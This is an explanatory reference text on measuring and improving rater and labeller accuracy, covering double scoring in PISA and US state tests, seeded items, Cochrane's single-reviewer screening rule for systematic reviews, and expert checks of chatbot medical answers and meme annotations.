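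OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Standards* (2020) require countries to send representatives to international coder training and to follow set procedures for single and multiple coding. Reviewers' evidence includes measures of agreement between coders, but the section on coding sets no minimum rate. If a country misses a standard, or its data look doubtful, reviewers judge how far the problem has affected quality and comparability, then recommend whether to include the data in the international results. PISA's governing board makes the final decision on data with technical anomalies, and a country can still use excluded data at home.

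This approach allows for differences between questions and countries, but makes it harder to know in advance how much disagreement is too much. The major problems the reviewers listed for 2022 mostly concerned sampling and comparability with the international scale. They also found that many participants had missed meetings, and the OECD stressed that attending coder training matters for comparability.

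### Correcting only the sampled answers

NAEP and PISA report results for groups, but many American states also give scores to individual students. Palermo writes in *The Quest for Consistency* that states typically double-score 10% to 20% of written answers. Palermo, who works for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, argues that states should not then resolve the disagreements they happen to find.

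He imagines two students who write answers of similar quality. Casey's answer falls into the 20% sample and receives a 0 and a 1, so it goes to a supervisor, who settles on 1. Leila's answer is not in the sample and keeps its single score of 0, so Casey ends up a point ahead because of the sampling.

Adjudicating the sampled disagreements also does little for overall accuracy. With two possible scores and 95% agreement, perfect adjudication lowers the error rate by 2.5 points among the answers scored twice. If those answers are 20% of the total, the overall error rate falls by half a point. Palermo's alternatives are to double-score and adjudicate every answer, or to adjust statistically for differences between scorers.

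Correcting only a sample of chatbot labels treats no student unfairly, but it leaves the other labels unchanged. If an audit finds errors in 5% of a random sample and the company corrects them, its best estimate of the error rate among the unchecked labels is still 5%.

### Seeded items

Palermo prefers to monitor scorers by mixing answers that experts have already scored into their ordinary work, without identifying them. He calls these answers "validity responses". This reference calls them seeded items, and the experts' scores are their reference labels.

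Unlike a second score, seeded items can reveal errors that raters share. They can also reveal drift if staff keep using items of the same difficulty throughout a project. Raters don't know which items are seeded, so they are less able to take special care with them than with a qualifying test.

Seeding takes time, because a few items give little information about one rater. The table compares two possible rules for suspending a rater, assuming that errors on different items are independent.

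| Rule for suspending a rater | Chance of suspending a rater who is right 95% of the time | Chance of suspending a rater who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors on 20 seeded items | 8% | 60% |
| 7 or more errors on 60 seeded items | 3% | 82% |

If one item in 20 is seeded, a scorer has to score 1,200 items to reach 60 seeded ones. A manager who wants to detect poor work sooner has to seed more items or accept more false alarms. Palermo suggests rescoring answers from scorers who do badly on seeded items. This focuses the extra work on the answers most likely to have been scored wrongly, and it treats all students with the same scorer alike.

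If the experts' reference label for a seeded item is wrong, raters who score the item correctly are marked wrong. Staff may also prefer items on which experts agree easily, which makes raters look more accurate than they are on ordinary material. If staff reuse a small set of items, raters may start to recognize them and remember the answers.

### Checking answers near a pass mark

When a test has a pass mark, second scores matter most for students close to it. Suppose a student's true score is one point above the mark and scoring errors have a standard deviation of two points. The student would fail about 31% of the time with one score, and about 24% of the time with the average of two independent scores. For a student ten points above the mark, one score is almost always enough. It therefore seems sensible to use a limited number of second scores on students near the mark, which is called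 targeted double-scoring.

The evidence for targeted double-scoring is weaker than this reasoning suggests. Xu and Wind (2025) compared targeted with random double-scoring in tests that mix question formats and found no notable psychometric advantage for targeting. One possible reason is that machine-scored questions make up part of the total, so a second human score can change it only slightly. Targeting also relies on the score that is in doubt. If a student who should score one point above the pass mark first receives a score four points below it, a rule that rechecks only scores within three points of the mark will miss the error.

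A second scoring of borderline answers can still be worthwhile for correcting decisions, but measuring error across the whole test requires a random sample, because borderline answers may be harder or easier to score than the rest. Similarly, a company that sends borderline chatbot answers to a second rater also needs to check some that the first rater found easy.

### When two raters overlap and one finishes alone

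Researchers often have two people rate part of a data set, report their agreement, and let one of them rate the rest. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) used labels produced this way in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*. Two experts had scored the explanations that 669 Israeli high-school students gave in answer to biology questions. A rubric listed ten things an explanation should include, and the experts marked each as present or absent.

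The experts rated about 5% of the answers together and then another 130 independently. Kappa ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the ten categories. One of the experts, who had also written the rubric, then scored the remaining 500 or so answers alone.

If half of the answers satisfy a category, a kappa of 0.89 corresponds to about 94.5% raw agreement, or seven disagreements in 130 answers. If the 130 were a random sample, the second expert would have disputed about 27 of the remaining 500 answers in that category. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is wide, from about 2% to 11%, or about 11 to 55 disputes. If the two experts were equally often at fault, perfect adjudication of the 27 disputes would have removed about 14 of the lone rater's errors. At a kappa of 0.98, it would have removed only two or three.

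For most research purposes, that is a small loss in return for about 500 fewer second ratings. Skipping those ratings is easier to justify here because the lone rater wrote the rubric and knew what each category was supposed to mean. Still, the overlap supports only the conclusion that a second rater of the same kind would have changed few labels, provided the lone rater kept working in the same way. The experts' joint session may have helped them understand the rubric correctly, but it could also have given them the same misunderstandings.

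Double rating done only at the start also cannot show whether the lone rater later becomes tired or careless. Researchers could spread the same 130 second ratings over the whole project at almost no extra cost, as NAEP does by sending answers to second scorers during scoring.

High average agreement can also hide poor agreement on a particular kind of answer. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues compared AI graders with the rubric's author on 304 answers that students wrote two years later. The GPT models were usually less than one category off on answers that were completely wrong or completely right. On answers with four to seven of the ten categories present, their average error was nearly always more than two categories. A double-scored sample made up mostly of very good and very bad answers would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers suggest letting AI score the extremes and having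 people score answers that appear to be in the middle.

The second human expert, who also scored all 304 answers, showed no such weakness. Averaged across score levels, the two experts differed on only 0.20 of the ten categories for one question and 0.29 for the other. But the second expert had discussed the rubric again with its author before starting, so the two could have adopted the same new reading. To test for drift over those two years, the author would have had to rescore some of the original answers without seeing the old scores.

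## Literature screening: dropping the second reviewer after 80% agreement

Medical researchers have published a rule for having two raters both label some of the items and one label the rest alone. They use it in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and draw a conclusion from them together. A database search returns hundreds or thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. The raters, called reviewers, read each title and abstract to decide which records to keep, then read the full text of those articles and make a final choice.

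Rejecting a relevant abstract is a much worse mistake than keeping an irrelevant one. Nobody may look at the rejected study again, while an irrelevant abstract only wastes the time someone spends on the full article before rejecting it. The usual standard is therefore for two reviewers to screen every record without seeing each other's decisions, and to settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person.

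### The rule and its 2024 revision

Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, also gives guidance on rapid reviews, which take shortcuts because a decision cannot wait. *Rapid reviews methods series* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Sommer and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of Cochrane's methods group, recommends that two reviewers independently screen a proportion of the records, for example 20%. The reviewers then resolve their conflicts and calculate how often they agreed. If they agreed on at least 80% of the records, one person screens each of the rest. Otherwise, both keep screening until their agreement improves.

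Teams drop the second reviewer to save time. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022) write in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* that screening with one reviewer takes about 60% less time than with two. But Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues advise against using a single reviewer from the start, citing evidence that this misses 13% of relevant studies. The 20% of records that both reviewers screen is meant to make the team confident that each member can judge correctly alone. That proportion can vary with the number of records and the complexity of the topic.

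An earlier version of the guidance (Cochrane, 2020) had a stronger safeguard, telling teams to have a second reviewer screen all the abstracts that the first had rejected. The 2023 paper mentions this check only as an option that saves little time. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out for abstracts. The update recommends at least 20% dual screening, and its example of high agreement is a kappa of 0.8 or more, rather than 80% raw agreement. Garritty and colleagues say that the 20% comes from their experience and has no evidence behind it. They suggest using two reviewers throughout, if possible, when a search yields only a few hundred records.

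### What 80% agreement measures

Whether the rule works depends on prevalence, the share of studies that are truly relevant, and on sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that a rater catches. Suppose a search returns 1,000 abstracts and 30 are relevant, a prevalence of 3%. This is realistic, since 3.3% of the records were eligible in the 24 reviews that Nama, Hennawy and colleagues (2021) examined in *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*.

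Suppose also that each reviewer wrongly keeps 5% of the irrelevant abstracts and that the two err independently. They then disagree on 9.5% of the irrelevant abstracts (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) and agree on about 878 of the 970. If each has sensitivity s, they disagree on a relevant abstract with probability 2s(1 − s).

| Each reviewer's behaviour | Relevant studies each misses, out of 30 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
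|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all relevant studies | 0 | 91% | 0.36 |
| Catches 86.6% | 4 | 90% | 0.28 |
| Catches half | 15 | 89% | 0.10 |
| Rejects every abstract | 30 | 100% | Undefined |

Raw agreement falls by less than two percentage points as the number of missed studies rises from zero to 15, because the irrelevant abstracts outnumber the relevant ones by more than 30 to one. All four pairs pass the 80% test, including the pair that finds nothing, which has 100% agreement. A pair would fail only if each reviewer kept more than about 11% of the irrelevant abstracts. The test therefore mostly detects reviewers who keep too much, which is the less serious mistake.

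Online volunteers produced a similar pattern in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review of treatments. After a short training module, the volunteers screened 10,198 records and caught 109 of the 123 studies the review team found eligible. Their decisions matched the team's final list on about 94% of records, compared with the nearly 99% they would have matched by rejecting every record.

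Raising the agreement threshold does not solve the problem. *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, which draws on COVID-19 reviews in Wales, describes a stricter practice in which a second person screens every article if agreement is below 95%. Two reviewers who rejected every article would agree completely and still pass, as would two raters who marked every chatbot answer safe.

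Kappa responds more strongly to missed studies, as the table shows, but a minimum of 0.8 would fail the reviewers in the first row by a wide margin, even though they miss nothing. Reviewers who never keep an irrelevant abstract would pass once each caught about 81% of the relevant ones, despite each missing about six in 30. Kappa treats keeping an irrelevant abstract and missing a relevant one alike, but a review needs people who keep an abstract when in doubt.

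Few teams may reach 0.8. In the first ten reviews that Nama and colleagues studied, the median kappa was 0.47 and the highest was 0.76, so none would have qualified for single screening. The median in the other 14 was 0.56. If teams follow the 2024 example strictly, many will keep the second reviewer throughout. That protects against missed studies, but some teams may fall short of 0.8 simply because they keep too many abstracts.

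### Six relevant abstracts in the trial period

A team could use the shared 20% to measure each reviewer's sensitivity directly, instead of agreement. But the first 200 abstracts in the example contain only about six relevant ones, which is too few to measure it well. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 86.6% has a 42% chance of catching all six. By the same reasoning as for a clean audit, catching all six shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is above about 61% (0.05^(1/6)).

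To support a claim of more than 95% sensitivity, a reviewer would have to catch 59 relevant studies without missing any. At a prevalence of 3%, that means screening nearly 2,000 abstracts. The reviews in the study by Nama and colleagues had a median of 26 eligible studies each, so in a typical review even dual screening of every record would not provide enough relevant studies. It would help if the team seeded the abstracts with studies that an earlier review on a similar question had included, and counted how many each reviewer kept.

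### How many studies one reviewer misses

The 13% figure comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform, trained them, and assigned them at random to 100 abstracts each on either a pharmacological or a public health topic. The participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 for each abstract. Two published systematic reviews supplied the reference labels. The researchers then calculated how accurate screening would be with one reviewer and with two.

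| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies caught (95% confidence interval) | 86.6% (80.6% to 91.2%) | 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) |
| Irrelevant studies rejected (95% confidence interval) | 79.2% (77.4% to 80.9%) | 68.7% (66.4% to 71.0%) |

If two reviewers each missed 13.4% of studies independently, both would miss 1.8% (0.134²), and the pair would catch 98.2%. Pairs in the trial caught 97.5%, with a confidence interval that includes 98.2% but also extends down to just over 95%. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether reviewers miss the same studies more often than they would if their misses were independent.

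Wrong inclusions do seem to be correlated, probably because some irrelevant abstracts look relevant to almost everyone. If pairs kept every abstract that either member kept, both members rejected 68.7% of the irrelevant ones in the trial. Independent reviewers would both have rejected only 62.7% (0.792²). If pairs did follow that rule, two participants would have agreed on about 79% of abstracts, so an average pair would have narrowly failed the 80% test. Most of their disagreements would have been about irrelevant abstracts that one of them kept, unless relevant studies were unusually common in the sample.

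Difficulty also varies by topic. *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020), an early report of the trial, states that single reviewers missed 16% of relevant studies on the public health topic and 9% on the pharmacological one. The pharmacological review accepted only randomised trials, while the public health review also accepted other designs. A reviewer who did well on one topic might therefore do worse on the next. The trial measured single screening by all reviewers, whether or not they had first agreed with a partner, so it does not test the 80% rule.

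A much older study shows that reviewers can agree on almost every record and still miss many eligible studies. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews*, Edwards, Clarke and colleagues (2002) had four reviewers screen 22,571 records in different pairs. Both members of a pair rejected all but 301 of the records, so they agreed on at least 98.7%. Yet a single reviewer missed 8% of the eligible reports on average, and 24% at worst.

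Pairs of reviewers in that study appeared to miss almost nothing, but the method made it hard to detect reports that both had missed. The reference list came from the full texts of records that at least one reviewer had kept, so it could not contain a report that both had rejected. Edwards and colleagues estimated the number of such reports from the overlap between what the two reviewers found. The simplest form of that calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent.

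*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) combined this study with three others. Across 23 single screenings by nine people, reviewers missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0% to 58%). The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three less experienced ones.

These medians hide how much one person's results can vary. An experienced reviewer in the 2002 study missed one of 30 eligible reports in one set of records, one of 20 in another and five of 24 in a third. If the first set had served as the trial period, the team would have had little reason to expect the five missed reports in the third.

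Experience is not a dependable safeguard either. Gartlehner and Affengruber found no significant effect of experience on correct decisions. In a later study by Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023), *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, the most experienced group wrongly rejected more than twice as many studies as the group with average experience, after adjusting for group size. The researchers did not investigate why, and the groups may have worked on searches of different difficulty.

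Strawbridge, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, object to any partial use of a second reviewer. In their hypothetical example, two people screen 500 of 1,000 articles and agree on 90%. They argue that the lone reviewer of the other 500 could discard 50 articles that might have been eligible.

That number overestimates the lost studies. A second reviewer would dispute about 50 of the 500 decisions, but if the two are equally strict, the lone reviewer will have kept about half of the disputed articles. Most of the 25 or so that this reviewer rejected would be irrelevant. In the 2002 study, 22% of the records that reviewers disagreed on turned out to be eligible, and at that rate five or six studies would be lost. With the figures from the 1,000-abstract example, the loss would be about two. Either loss could still matter in a review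 with only 26 eligible studies.

### Studies that two reviewers both miss

Reviewers who read the same uninformative abstract are likely to make the same mistake. Affengruber and colleagues describe an orthopaedic review in which dual screening wrongly rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications, or 8%, because their titles and abstracts contained too little information. The review team found all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies it had included. In another case, teams of reviewers judged full articles in languages other than English and wrongly rejected six of 53 eligible ones.

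A third reviewer with the same abstract would probably have missed many of those 11 publications too. The reference lists worked because they offered different evidence, namely that another researcher had read the study and thought it worth citing. This is only one review, and Affengruber and colleagues rate the study behind it as having a high risk of bias. Still, the case suggests that teams could use some of the time they save on second screening for a check that does not depend on the abstract.

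### Whether the missed studies change the conclusion

A missed study does little harm if the others lead to the same answer. Waffenschmidt and colleagues found seven single-reviewer screenings for which researchers had recalculated the combined results without the missed studies. The results changed negligibly or not at all in four, all by experienced reviewers, and substantially in the other three.

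The same person, who had more than two years of experience, did all three of the harmful screenings and missed 11 of 19 studies in one, seven of 36 in another and three of 18 in the last. This happened even though the reviewers had first practised on 50 potentially relevant records. A more experienced colleague who screened the same three sets missed four studies in total. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that vague research questions may have left too much to the reviewer's interpretation, since both did best on the most narrowly defined question.

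The 2023 study gives more reassuring results. It followed 11 searches for reports by the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses medical treatments. Three people independently screened the results of each search, for a total of 33 single screenings. They missed 29 studies, but the institute would have found 24 of these through other sources, such as study registries and reference lists. Leaving out the remaining five did not change the conclusion of any report.

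These results support single screening in an organisation that also searches elsewhere. They are weaker evidence for single screening in a rapid review that skips the other searches to save time, and Affengruber and colleagues report that only half of published rapid reviews checked reference lists. Waffenschmidt and colleagues add that readers may distrust a report with missing studies even when its conclusion is right. Their count also excludes studies that all three screeners rejected, so it doesn't measure how often all three missed a relevant study.

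### One reviewer for the easy rejections

The 80% rule removes the second reviewer from easy and difficult abstracts alike. Nama and colleagues tested a more selective approach, in which a single reviewer can reject an abstract only for reasons that rarely turn out to be wrong. They used 24 reviews from a children's hospital and research centre in Ottawa, where two people had screened each record and noted their reasons for any rejection. They then calculated what would have happened if the first reviewer's rejection had been final in certain cases.

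In the ten reviews they used to develop the approach, letting one reviewer reject any record lost 8.6% of the eligible studies. Rejections for two or more reasons lost only 1.2%, and those for four or more lost none. Five individual reasons also lost none: the record was a conference abstract, a review article or a case report, the research was not on humans, or the participants were in the wrong age group. Reviewers made more mistakes when they rejected a study because of its diagnosis, treatment or outcome, which require more interpretation.

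The researchers turned these results into five rules for single-reviewer rejection. The strictest allowed it only for the five reasons with no losses. The broadest also allowed it for three other reasons with losses below 1% (wrong language, study design or setting) and whenever the reviewer gave at least two reasons. The table applies the results from the ten reviews to 1,000 abstracts with 30 relevant studies. The row for the Cochrane rule assumes that passing the agreement test does not change how many studies a lone reviewer misses.

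| Arrangement | Abstracts read, counting both reviewers | Relevant studies lost compared with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers for everything | 2,000 | None |
| One can reject for five reliable reasons | About 1,850 | None |
| One can reject under the broadest rule | About 1,620 | 0.6 |
| Two for the first 20%, one for the rest | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| One reviewer for everything | 1,000 | 2.6 |

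The Cochrane rule saves about twice as much reading as the broadest selective rule but loses more than three times as many studies. The selective rule saves about 660 readings for each study lost, compared with about 390 for the Cochrane rule. The selective rule is therefore the better choice for a team that has time for the extra reading.

All five selective rules caught more than 98% of the eligible studies in the 14 reviews that the researchers had set aside for testing, and they spared the second reviewer between 10.5% and 48.2% of the records. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues consider the approach a valid option for abstracts with several reasons for rejection or one clear, objective reason.

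A team that adopts the approach should still have someone blindly screen a random sample of the single-reviewer rejections, for three reasons. Most of the 24 reviews were about children, so participants' age may have been an unusually useful reason for rejection. The reference labels came from the same dual screening, so studies that both reviewers missed did not count as losses. The reviewers also did not know that their reasons would determine whether anyone checked their work. If they had known, some might have added a second reason to finish sooner.

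Labelling teams could divide their work similarly. One rater might be enough to discard chatbot answers that are blank or in the wrong language, while two raters judge whether the rest are unsafe. The team would first need dual labels, as Nama and colleagues had, to learn which reasons for discarding answers are reliable.

### Software as the second reviewer

Another way to save time is to replace the second reviewer with software. In 2023, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues considered it promising to pair one human reviewer with machine learning, at least for reviews of treatments, but advised against full automation. The idea is more attractive now that language models can read an abstract and apply written criteria to it. In November 2025, however, Strawbridge and colleagues declined to recommend automated tools for any part of a systematic review because nobody had validated them thoroughly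 enough, though they expected to revisit that position as the tools improved.

Some software only changes the order in which reviewers read the records. The German study tested two such programs, EPPI Reviewer and Rayyan, which learn from a reviewer's decisions and move likely relevant abstracts to the front. Halfway through the records, reviewers had found an average of 88% of the relevant citations with EPPI Reviewer and 66% with Rayyan. In two of the ten screenings with EPPI Reviewer, the figures were only 43% and 60%. Stopping halfway would have been risky with either program, although the ordering could help a team decide which records most need a second reader.

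A language model that makes its own decisions needs a different test. Suppose a human reviewer catches 26 of 30 relevant studies and a model catches 27. If the model's three misses are all among the human's four, the two together find 27 studies. If none are, they find all 30. The human and the model disagree about one relevant study in the first case and seven in the second, so the model that agrees more with the human is the worse second reviewer. The model's sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference. A useful validation would report how many of the relevant studies missed by human reviewers were found by the model, using reference labels that do not come only from those reviewers.

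## Medical answers from chatbots: what first raters pass and experts question

Two raters can agree that a statement is right because neither knows enough to see that it is wrong. When asked about a teenager's greasy stools, a chatbot named ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the large bowel, as a possible cause. The disease usually occurs well past the part of the gut that absorbs fat, but a second rater who doesn't know this will find the statement plausible and pass it, as the first did. The example comes from *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of how different groups of people look for factual errors in medical answers.

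### How answers reached the experts

The study covers 541 answers that the chatbots Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 gave to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Software based on a language model proposed the questions, and a researcher picked realistic ones. All 140 answers from GPT-4.1 came from a prompt designed to insert a factual error, so the study's error rates don't describe ordinary chatbot use. The researchers split each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer on average.

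The first raters were six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. Under the instructions, all raters were to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate, and they did not have to verify references. At least two raters judged each of 1,741 sections that contained factual claims. They unanimously passed 1,333, unanimously found an error in six, and disagreed on 402.

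Two more groups, recruited through the online platform Prolific, then judged 834 sections. The 21 medical experts worked mostly from existing knowledge, while the 156 fact checkers had to search for published evidence. Both groups knew from the start that earlier reviewers had noticed problems. They gave a first judgement, read the reviewers' comments and could then revise their judgement, so this was a sighted check.

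| Why a section went to the experts and fact checkers | Sections |
|---|---|
| First raters disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5, used as an automatic checker, reported an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had been told to insert an error, and nobody had found one | 35 |
| First raters reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Random selection | 0 |

### Krippendorff's alpha for the three groups

Cecil and Freedman measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. It is

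α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how often two labels for the same item differ, and Dₑ is how often two labels would differ if one drew them at random from the whole collection. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa.

Pairs of medical experts judged 114 of the sections, giving the label "error" 202 times and "no error" 26 times. The two experts disagreed on 22 sections, so Dₒ is 22/114, or 19.3%. Two labels drawn at random from the 228 would differ 20.3% of the time (2 × 202 × 26, divided by 228 × 227). Alpha is therefore only 0.05, although the experts agreed on 81% of sections.

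| | First raters | Medical experts | Fact checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections with two or more judgements | 1,741 | 114 | 203 |
| Agreed on "error" | 2% | 79% | 58% |
| Agreed on "no error" | 86% | 2% | 9% |
| Disagreed | 12% | 19% | 33% |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Like kappa, alpha is hard to interpret when one label dominates, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27. More strikingly, the later groups mostly agreed that sections were wrong, whereas the first raters had mostly agreed that they were right.

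### Selection or expertise

The first raters judged everything the chatbots wrote, while the later groups judged only sections where there was already some sign of an error. The results therefore don't by themselves show that the experts saw errors the first raters lacked the knowledge to see.

The choice of sections alone can reverse the pattern. Suppose every judge labels 90% of sections correctly and errs independently of the others. If 10% of sections contain errors, two judges agree on "no error" 73% of the time and on "error" 9% of the time. If they instead judge a selected set in which 85% of sections contain errors, they agree on "error" 69% of the time and on "no error" 13% of the time. Cecil and Freedman say the contrast is what one would expect from how they chose the sections.

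A fairer comparison uses the same 834 sections for both groups. On average, the first raters found errors in 17% of them and the medical experts in 84%. This comparison still exaggerates the difference in skill, since 424 of the sections were chosen because the first raters had found nothing wrong in them.

The experts also had help from the comments. They reported errors in 65% of sections at first and in 85% after reading them, and changed about a third of the sections they had initially considered correct to "error". In the ulcerative colitis case, the expert saw nothing wrong until reading a comment by GPT-5 that identified the mistake, then called it a major error. That comment was right, but a persuasive wrong one could have had the same effect. The experts were also told to count non-existent publications as minor errors, whereas the first raters had been told not to check references.

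Missing medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the medical professionals among the first raters did worst. Measured against the medical experts' labels, they caught 12% of errors, while the students caught 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups judged different sections, so the ranking is uncertain, but the professionals were also the only first raters who didn't have to look anything up.

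*MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write deliberately wrong answers to health questions and mixed these with correct ones. Medical experts and laypeople then judged answers drawn at random from three collections of questions, so earlier raters' opinions did not affect which answers were chosen.

| Source of the questions | Answers experts judged correctly | Answers laypeople judged correctly |
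|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 81% | 67% |
| Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 59% | 51% |
| Questions about medicines | 73% | 58% |

The experts did better on all three, but they were far from reliable. About 74% of the answers in the full collection contained errors, so someone who labeled every answer as wrong would have matched the experts on medicines and beaten them on the library's questions. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' labels and the intended ones, which is hard to reconcile with such low accuracy. The experts said they found errors by combining their own knowledge with trusted medical references. Some of their advantage may therefore come from knowing which references to check, and a company could partly provide that knowledge to raters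 assigned to judge answers outside their field.

### Errors that every first rater passed

Medical experts reviewed some of the sections that the first raters had unanimously passed, and found many of them wrong. Cecil and Freedman therefore show that the first raters sometimes all made the same error, but cannot say how often.

The 389 sections flagged only by GPT-5 include some that a single first rater had read, and those can't show whether raters share errors. But GPT-5's reported accuracy figures imply that it flagged roughly 210 to 275 of the 1,333 sections that two or more raters had unanimously passed. The medical experts rejected only 62 of GPT-5's flags in the entire study, so even if all 62 were in these sections, the experts confirmed errors in about 150 of them. If the experts were right, at least 11% of the unanimously passed sections contained an error.

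The true share could be much higher, because more than 1,000 of the 1,333 sections were never rechecked. GPT-5 had not flagged those sections, but it missed errors in others. Among the 242 sections in the experts' pool that it had not flagged, the medical experts found errors in about 71% and the fact checkers in 48%. These percentages don't carry over to the unchecked sections, because the first raters had disagreed on most of the 242.

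First raters can often miss the same errors even if their mistakes are uncorrelated. Judged against the medical experts' labels, an individual first rater caught 21% of errors. Two such raters erring independently would miss the same 62% of errors (0.79²), so a second rater can't do much to correct the first. Three would miss the same 49%. These shares are higher if the raters also lack the same knowledge.

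Errors that the first raters miss also distort any test that treats their labels as correct. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 against the raters' unanimous labels, only 2% of its flags counted as right. After the experts corrected the labels, 90% did. Some of that rise occurred because GPT-5's own flags determined which labels the experts reviewed. But new runs of GPT-5 that played no part in choosing the sections still scored 82%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83%.

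Cecil and Freedman found similar omissions in MedExpert, a separate collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and medical experts found errors in 51 of them. Cecil and Freedman caution that their definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's, so this was not an audit under the original rules.

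To measure shared errors, the researchers would have needed to give the experts a random sample of the unanimously passed sections. The experts would have had to use the same definition of an error and judge the sections without seeing comments or knowing how the first raters had voted. The researchers could have mixed these sections with disputed ones to avoid signalling that they had passed. With a sample of 300, they could have estimated the proportion with shared errors to within about three percentage points if the true proportion were near 10%. This would have added about a third to the 834 sections that the experts judged.

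### Weekly expert checks on labels for memes

An expert can also check labels while the work is going on. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) followed two teams who labelled 10,000 memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, appeals to fear and blaming a complex problem on a single cause. Two annotators labelled each meme independently, first from its text and then from the whole image. Afterwards they agreed on joint labels with a third person, called a consolidator.

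Each week, an expert in argumentation relabelled about 100 memes, wrote a report on the errors and discussed them with the team. In all, the expert checked 1,661 memes and sorted the errors into three types.

| Error in the team's labels, according to the expert | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed: the team overlooked a technique | 1,102 |
| Incorrect: the team reported a technique that was absent | 706 |
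| Substituted: the team chose the wrong technique for the right stretch of text | 193 |

More than half of the errors were omissions. An expert who reviewed only the labels the teams had given would have missed them, because finding an omission requires checking the meme itself.

The weekly charts cover incorrect and missed labels, which responded differently to feedback. Incorrect labels were usually rare but rose sharply in certain weeks, often for one or two techniques, and fell after the expert discussed them. Bassi and colleagues think annotators misunderstood a definition, which an explanation can fix. Missed labels stayed common for several techniques throughout. The researchers suggest that annotators were overloaded or inattentive, or read the memes differently, which a clearer definition would not solve.

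Overall, the larger team made significantly fewer errors after the first week. But every annotator received feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement. The sharp rises in errors might also have passed without the expert, since an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one. And because the same expert taught the annotators and judged their work, some of the improvement could come from annotators adopting the expert's opinions.

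Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement between annotators is an inadequate measure of correctness, because annotators did not reliably agree more with the expert in weeks when they agreed more with one another. This evidence is limited because, with only about a dozen weekly sessions, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. There is clearer evidence that discussion improved agreement with the expert. Kappa between individual annotators and the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across the sessions, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the joint labels.

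Weekly expert checks are expensive, so the researchers built a model that uses the current error rate to schedule the expert's next check. The estimated total cost is 4,716 with this model and 5,469 with the fixed schedule, though the researchers warn against taking the comparison literally. The model assumes that annotators' error rate falls with every mistake the expert discusses, but the actual rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh sessions. A team that had cut its checks after six weeks of progress could have missed both jumps.

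### When experts disagree

One objection is that an expert's label is only another opinion. The medical experts and fact checkers disagreed many times. For example, when a chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue, the medical expert considered this correct, but the fact checker found no mention of it on major clinics' websites and called it a fabrication.

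Raters can also give the same label while disagreeing about a claim. Another chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The medical expert and the fact checker both found a major error in that section, which contained several other claims. The fact checker objected to the calorie figure, citing a children's hospital that recommends 30% to 50% extra for many teenagers. But the expert thought that many children need two to three times the usual amount.

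Doctors often disagree in larger collections too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers met set criteria, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. They also cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis about 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities.

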